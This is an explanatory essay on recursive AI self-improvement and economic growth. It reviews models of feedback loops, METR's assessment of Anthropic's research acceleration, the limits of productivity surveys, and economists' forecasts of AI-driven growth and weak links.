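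One estimate suggests that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. This shows that experiments matter a lot to the company, but not how well it could manage with fewer. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be rough, but hardly anything better exists at present.

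Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to deliver their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others in which the efficiency of initial training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. In an extreme version, a company's training compute would limit how much it could gain from better algorithms. AI researchers could keep inventing better methods, but the models would stop improving until the company bought more chips.

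### The time around the loop

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each new idea immediately made the researchers more efficient. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of explosion are possible.

If every generation of AI takes at least a week, only a finite number of generations can pass by any given date. If each makes a finite improvement, capability on that date is still finite, however large the improvements are. "Singular" growth, in which capability goes to infinity by a particular date, therefore requires the generation time to approach zero.

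For AI capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the time each generation takes must shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If successive generations take ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a single year. If they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have passed. When the total is finite, adding the same fixed amount of capability each generation is enough for capability to reach infinity, because there are infinitely many generations.

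Ord's example is a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would double the AIs' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In reality, the time needed to build chip factories can't keep halving like this.

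Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose an ability improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It would be about 310 times higher after a year, but still finite after a century. In the simple growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but Ord shows that this result follows from the choice of equation. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite becomes the normal case.

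Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for the loop in which AI improves AI. An AI can redesign the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but this loop would soon run out of improvements unless the model itself got better. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to bring any benefit, and a successor to today's most advanced way of making chips could take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

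For example, if each generation makes AI three times as capable, capability triples annually with one generation a year, but grows 81-fold a year with one every three months. Ord's result is strong evidence against literally infinite growth, but only weak evidence against the intelligence-explosion view, since the speed-ups in "AI 2027" are large but finite. Ord says that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerously fast.

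*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one used for epidemics, which weighs the strength of the feedback against the growing difficulty of progress. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. How fast they grow also depends on the length of a cycle, just as an infection that doubles with every generation spreads much faster if a generation lasts two days than if it lasts two months. A feedback loop could pass the threshold of 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could be rapid for other reasons without the loop passing it.

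### Published estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought studied past software progress to see whether automated research could set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues report that the historical record doesn't suggest software progress accelerates with a constant research workforce. An explosion would therefore require AI to add to the research effort. According to Ord, Eth and Davidson also considered AI that keeps shortening its own training time, but didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

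Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the current strength of the feedback loop. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds to research effort, and how much extra efficiency adds to the ECI. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress can accelerate without more human researchers or chips.

They set r at about 1 because efficiency and the numbers of staff and chips had all roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

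Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself.

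The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumed value of r. One estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite puts efficiency growth across the whole process of building a model at tenfold a year, not threefold. If inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. With Gundlach's figure of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. Inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

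The 9% is also an average, and each new point probably helps researchers more than earlier ones did. If the last four of the 16 points alone had doubled research effort, each would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop seems to be getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twice as strong. Different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers could explain some of this gap. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The survey covered different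 people, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on the measured speed-up inside AI companies.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a sceptical conclusion in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, a newsletter essay from November 2026. Smith reports that they find faster AI progress, but with each unit of progress costing more in research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is a good reason to reject models that assume research stays equally difficult. But as with computer chips, r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find, so judging whether an explosion is likely also requires an estimate of how fast AI adds to research effort.

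Most of these calculations leave out AI's revenue. Better models earn more, which buys more chips, which help train better models. Davidson and colleagues include such loops in a model of the whole economy and find that growth could become explosive if AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. However, their model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to exactly 1, which rules out the possibility that tasks only people can do hold back everything else. They agree that such bottlenecks are important, so 13% is better read as the threshold in an unusually favourable case. Loops that depend on chips and revenue are also likely to be slower than those confined to software.

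Better measurements would narrow the range of these estimates but might not settle the question. Ord shows that whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the curve, so returns measured over a few years can't prove or disprove it. Returns above 1 would be evidence for an explosion, and stronger evidence if they were rising while development cycles got shorter. AI companies could publish both figures, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of these companies' research spending goes on running AI researchers.

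## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies hold most of the data that would answer this question. METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, is the closest an outside group has come to examining that data. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Before the project, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration. AI research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on growing computing power, so METR thought it would speed up greatly only with a remarkable increase in some other input. After eleven weeks, most of the project's staff believed the pace had roughly doubled.

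### What METR examined

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Zvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become.

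Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment was therefore more like an audit than an experiment. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but the data came from Anthropic, the company it was assessing, which withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

This access let METR date each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, rather than by its public release. A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If a company began holding its models back for longer, its progress would appear to slow to outsiders even if it was speeding up internally. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

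### How much faster the models improve

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it had in the two years before.

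| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

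Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because of the newer models. The data from public models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with little other change in pace. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible, but there is only about a year of data after the break.

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends heavily on assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a test might have become slightly better or much better, depending on how hard the last few questions are. This is a growing problem because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many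 of its benchmarks. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A related concern is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

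AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so faster progress on it might not mean faster progress at messier work. But METR thinks it could also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

The benchmark data are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but they don't reliably show how much faster. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled also relies on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

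### Computing power, hiring and AI

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training, says it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more computing power, but so did everyone in the years before October 2025. If training compute grew 3.5-fold a year both before and after that date, it would have contributed to progress in both periods but couldn't explain why progress sped up.

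The finding leaves other explanations open because it covers only the computing power Anthropic used for training. Computing power still contributes a great deal to progress, and a company might also speed up by running more experiments or hiring more people to think of them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, this would mean that AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and that without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. If the current pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only about 0.24, and if it is 3 times, AI adds 1.6. So even if the 80% is correct, AI's contribution is uncertain because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

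The 80% figure is very uncertain. METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. Nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI, so METR had to weigh several kinds of indirect evidence, including interviews with staff about how they worked.

### What outsiders can't check

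METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

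Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what causes the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, since a method that doubles the pace of AI research would be valuable to competitors and might be dangerous if it spread. But it also means the evidence becomes harder to share as it becomes more important. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to release its own analysis within weeks.

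An earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, shows why the difference between public and private evidence matters. The public version described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Nothing in the public version was clearly false, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

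The distinction mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

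It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias its disclosures. KSL reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But crossing a safety threshold is awkward for a company that had called for the industry to slow down. METR acknowledges that it has interests too. It could lose access to AI companies if it criticises redactions, and one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

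METR was well informed and had expected a different answer, so outsiders should probably give its assessment more weight than an AI company's own claims, but less than a study that other researchers can repeat. A similar investigation of OpenAI or Google by a different group would help a lot, even if those companies also redacted the details.

### Why people feel faster than they are

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, so asking researchers may not be a reliable alternative to estimating the speedup from benchmarks. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on projects they knew well and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

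The trial used AI tools that are now very old, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps today. Programmers in METR's follow-up were probably faster with AI, but the experiment had become hard to run. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks they thought AI would help with most. The measured benefit is therefore too small. METR (2026) discussed the newer data in a February progress report, as part of its work on improving how it assesses acceleration.

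Staff at Anthropic have reported growing benefits from AI. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people. They said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their work to Claude, mostly the tedious parts, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). In 2026, engineers reported being about four times as productive with Mythos. By October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, which the Indian Express describes as double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

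The October figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, in which people voted with emoji. METR gave these polls very little weight. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks exactly what the fourfold survey's question was and how long people spent answering it, and wants Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates.

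Honest answers to such a survey can also be far too high. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Suppose a researcher used to run only her 2 most promising experiments each week and now runs 20. If the other 18 are worth a tenth as much on average, the value of her weekly work has risen from 2 to 3.8, which is less than twofold, but she might report that she is ten times as productive.

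Counting code doesn't require people to judge their own productivity, but it can also overstate gains. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the code figures are informative. He calculates that, if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption that each line is as useful seems doubtful, because when code takes less effort to write, people will also ask for code that wasn't worth writing before. Still, Anthropic's researchers would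 have to be wasting an enormous amount of code for an eightfold increase to reflect no gain in productivity.

### Work that AI leads

These figures mostly concern people using AI as an assistant. A self-improvement loop without people would require AI to do research by itself, and the evidence that it can is much weaker.

Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and Claude's share of the work isn't necessarily its share of the value. An agent could lead the cleaning of a dataset or a routine series of tests without influencing what the next model will be like.

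METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The finding is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work if that quarter includes few of the most important decisions.

Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the remaining work being about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already does. Companies probably hand over the easiest work first, so the last part could take much longer than the trend suggests. It could also go faster if stronger models arrive sooner.

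AI agents working alone still fell short in an independent test in July 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues ran "shadow evaluations", in which agents tackled the questions behind two unpublished research papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

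The original authors were good judges because they understood these questions better than almost anyone, but they may have preferred their own approach. The test also covered only two papers, and companies have since released stronger models. It is most useful for separating two skills that benchmarks often combine, since the agents could build and run everything the project required and still fail to produce research that experts would accept.

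OpenAI's internal data suggest something similar. Naam interprets them as showing that the length of real tasks AI could do reliably there grew far more slowly than benchmark trends implied. OpenAI has also devoted a rapidly growing share of its research computing power to AI coding. If both claims are right, the company was getting a lot more work from its agents without being able to give them much longer tasks. Completing more short tasks can speed up research considerably, but someone still has to divide the project into pieces and decide what to do with the results.

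### How the measurements fit together

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks without AI: four for writing code, three for waiting on experiments, and three for choosing the question and interpreting the results. AI now makes the coding twelve times as fast, so it takes about two days. AI also halves the time spent choosing the question and interpreting the results, because it can find old results and draw graphs. The experiments take as long as before. The project now takes a little under five weeks, about half as long.

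In this example, an engineer who says she codes twelve times as fast is right, and so is a manager who says the project takes half as long. An outside expert might also be right to reject the paper AI would have written alone, because the AI chose a poor question. How much AI helps engineers, how well it does research alone and how fast research progresses overall are different measures, and one can increase much more than another.

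Faster projects also don't necessarily lead to faster progress, because further improvements can take more effort to find. Suppose research effort has to triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling. If the number of staff grows by only 50% a year, AI has to double what each person achieves every year to keep progress from slowing. Naam argues in his essay on the "intelligence explosion" that better AI may be needed merely to maintain the pace. So staff can correctly report getting much more help from AI each year while the models improve at a steady rate.

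METR's estimate of a speedup of about 2 doesn't show that the pace is still rising. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled once and stayed there, it would make twenty years of progress at the old rate in ten years. That would be very important, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because it saw no strong sign of diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view.

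### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Whether AI can take over the rest of the work depends largely on what kind of work it is. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has gone from school exercises to major unsolved problems in a few years. If he is right, the failures of 2026 are probably temporary, and AI should soon become an excellent researcher.

The comparison is good in some respects. Most AI research is done entirely on computers, and researchers can often judge whether a new training method worked by a number, such as a score for how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. An AI company can therefore let its systems try thousands of small ideas and train them on the ones that succeed, much as it trains them on mathematical problems.

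But a valid proof stays valid, while a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Researchers also have to decide what makes a model good, which looks very little like proving theorems, and the usual scores can mislead them. Models did badly at designing evaluations, which is part of this work, in METR's November tests.

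Naam's argument would apply even if the comparison were perfect. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and helps improve itself. His main objection is that progress gets harder, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and he thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to make up for this. On this view, even if an AI were as good at research as it is at mathematics, each improvement could still require many more resources than the last.

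Patel and Naam are therefore partly answering different questions. Patel asks whether AI can do the research, while Naam asks how much the research will achieve. For an intelligence explosion to happen, AI must be able to do the research and the research must achieve a lot.

METR's assessment is more relevant to Naam's argument than to Patel's. Naam wrote in his September essay that there were no signs of a runaway acceleration. METR's later finding of a doubling doesn't contradict that, since a doubling falls short of a runaway acceleration. But Naam also sees sharply diminishing returns in the available data, whereas METR saw no strong diminishing returns inside Anthropic. They looked at different companies and used different measures, so both could be right. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of evidence. Naam says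 that better data are needed and that he could be another forecaster who underestimated AI.

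## From capable AI to growth and jobs

METR's estimate covers research at one company, while economists forecast how much more a whole country will produce once AI can do many kinds of work. Their forecasts range from less than 0.1% of extra growth a year to an economy that doubles every year or two. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how much the tasks left to people will hold back growth, rather than from how capable each economist expects AI to become.

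### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which makes the calculation very simple. The gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. His figures are roughly these:

- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and companies would find it profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years. That is about 4.6% of all tasks.
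- On those tasks, AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Productivity would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, the ten-year gain equals about four months of ordinary growth.

The method is sound for small changes, but the result can't be more reliable than the inputs. If companies used AI for all the tasks it could help with, and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 5.7%. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Acemoglu's estimate of savings also comes from early experiments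 with chatbots, so it is a reasonable guide to the tools of 2023 but a poor one to agents that work on their own.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, if more fields of science could make progress by using large amounts of computing power, productivity growth might double. Acemoglu's multiplication covers savings on work people already do, so it is of little use for estimating the effects of AI that speeds up invention or replaces most workers.

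### Weak links

In 2019 Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what would happen if AI took over most work, including research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, they found that growth could in principle become infinite, but that sectors that are hard to improve would hold it back. The economist William Baumol had described this effect decades earlier. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, while a factory makes a television in a fraction of the time. As televisions get cheaper, people spend more of their income on things like haircuts, so the slow sectors have more and more influence on overall growth.

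Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Then:

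Output compared with before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks. The lower it is, the less an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

| What AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
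| Half of all paid work (one third of the economy) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times as much | 20 times as much | 8,000 times as much |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely good software would make the United States less than 1% richer, even though software is what AI does best. The table also shows how much the result depends on σ, which is hard to measure. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labour and capital in the American economy. Substitution between tasks is slightly different, so these estimates don't settle which column is right.

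In Jones and Tonetti's formula, "nothing else changes" means that people whose work AI takes over don't do anything else. Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model but let these people move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives ten times as much output. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a hundred times as much, because ten times as many people and machines now work on the last 10%. With σ at 0.3, automating a third of the economy would raise output by about 79% if people can move to the remaining tasks, rather than 19% if they can't.

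Neither assumption is realistic. Many programmers could become electricians or nurses, but it would take time, and some wouldn't be good at the new job. The static formula is therefore closer to the truth in the first few years, and the version in which workers change occupations is probably closer after a decade or two.

### How slowly growth accelerates

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. To set its parameters, they first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They conclude that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Moving a task from people to machines raises growth because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster.

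This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody has records of which tasks companies automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum for the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

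Their main simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation. Growth rises gradually, reaching only 2.5% a year in 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed constant. In a more extreme simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical American rate, so it is more useful for showing how slowly even explosive growth might begin than for predicting when it will happen.

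The very long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Workers would then receive nearly all the income, because their work would be the only thing still scarce. If machines can do everything, growth explodes and nearly all the income goes to the machines' owners. In the main simulation, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years.

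Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than AI researchers do. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their forecasts suggest, since Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once the last weak links are gone. They mostly disagree about when that will happen. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), for instance, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come earlier than even the more extreme simulation allows.

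The simulation based on past automation is a good forecast only if AI automates tasks at about the same speed as tractors and spreadsheets did. An AI that could learn any new task by itself would break that pattern, because companies would no longer need a new machine for each task. Whether strong AGI is coming soon therefore matters more than the value of σ.

### How growth could become explosive

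Economists often call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At that rate, the economy would double every two to three years. The last century gives little reason to expect this, since income per person in the richest countries grew by a steady 2% or so a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looks much further back and writes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

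The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI systems can do people's work, more output can pay for more AI workers, and the loop starts again.

Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition precisely. Let d be the returns to everything an economy can build more of, so that doubling those things multiplies output by 2^d. Let r be the returns to research for the economy as a whole. Growth accelerates if:

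r + d > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.32, far lower than most estimates for software. Today an economy can build machines but not people, and machines account for roughly 0.3 of output, so d is roughly 0.3. Together r and d come to about 0.6, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could build everything it needed, and d might be close to 1. Doubling all the inputs, including research effort, would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, and each round of reinvestment would produce a larger one. Explosive growth is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find much faster in the wider economy than in AI research.

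Growth could be explosive for a while even without any new ideas, simply because companies could make AI workers quickly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, this requires:

Cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

One estimate of the computing power of a human brain implies that enough hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. At that price, a society would have to save and invest only about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, which is also plausible, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the society would have to invest all of its output. The cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, so the price would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, and a welding robot can cost $100,000.

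These models make explosive growth much more plausible than the last century's steady growth suggests. But they assume AI that can replace people at nearly everything, so they don't show that explosive growth is likely soon. Davidson also considers stagnation plausible, because population growth is slowing and there will be fewer new researchers.

### What could prevent it

Governments might block AI's economic effects by restricting large training runs or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay the effects rather than prevent them, because any country that allowed AI would become much richer and stronger than those that didn't. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and England gave up in the 1840s. However, smuggling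 a machine out of a country is easier than secretly running much of an economy on AI, and the public often wants the rules in hospitals and courts.

Physical limits would also end explosive growth fairly soon, but they wouldn't stop it from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people could use perhaps a thousand times as much energy as now and build on about a hundred times as much land. If output needed land in the same proportion as today, growth of 30% a year would use all the available land in less than 18 years. How quickly companies can build factories and power stations might matter more. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, which is half of what explosive growth requires.

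Another objection is that people may prefer that other people do certain things. Few parents would want a robot to bring up their child, and football fans want to watch human players. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that this objection underestimates how well truly capable AI could replace people. Their argument is convincing for accountants, but less so for work that customers pay for partly because a human does it. If people came to spend most of their income on human company and care, these services would be permanent weak links, and measured growth could stay low even in a society of enormous material wealth.

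Automation might also take a long time. If AI multiplied output by 10,000 over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year and never have to be explosive. The same increase over 35 years would mean average growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could plausibly take, partly because computing power and software improve so quickly. Their estimate seems overconfident for physical work, since they also think general-purpose robots could need far more data and research.

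Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one does could still be large. If there were five, each with an independent 15% chance of preventing it, the chance of avoiding them all would be 44%. The true figure is probably higher because the obstacles overlap. For example, a low σ makes several of them worse at once. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

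### Ordinary work before research

Erdil later defended a more specific view with Matthew Barnett in the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think AI's greatest benefit will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, whereas AI companies' leaders often say it will come from faster science.

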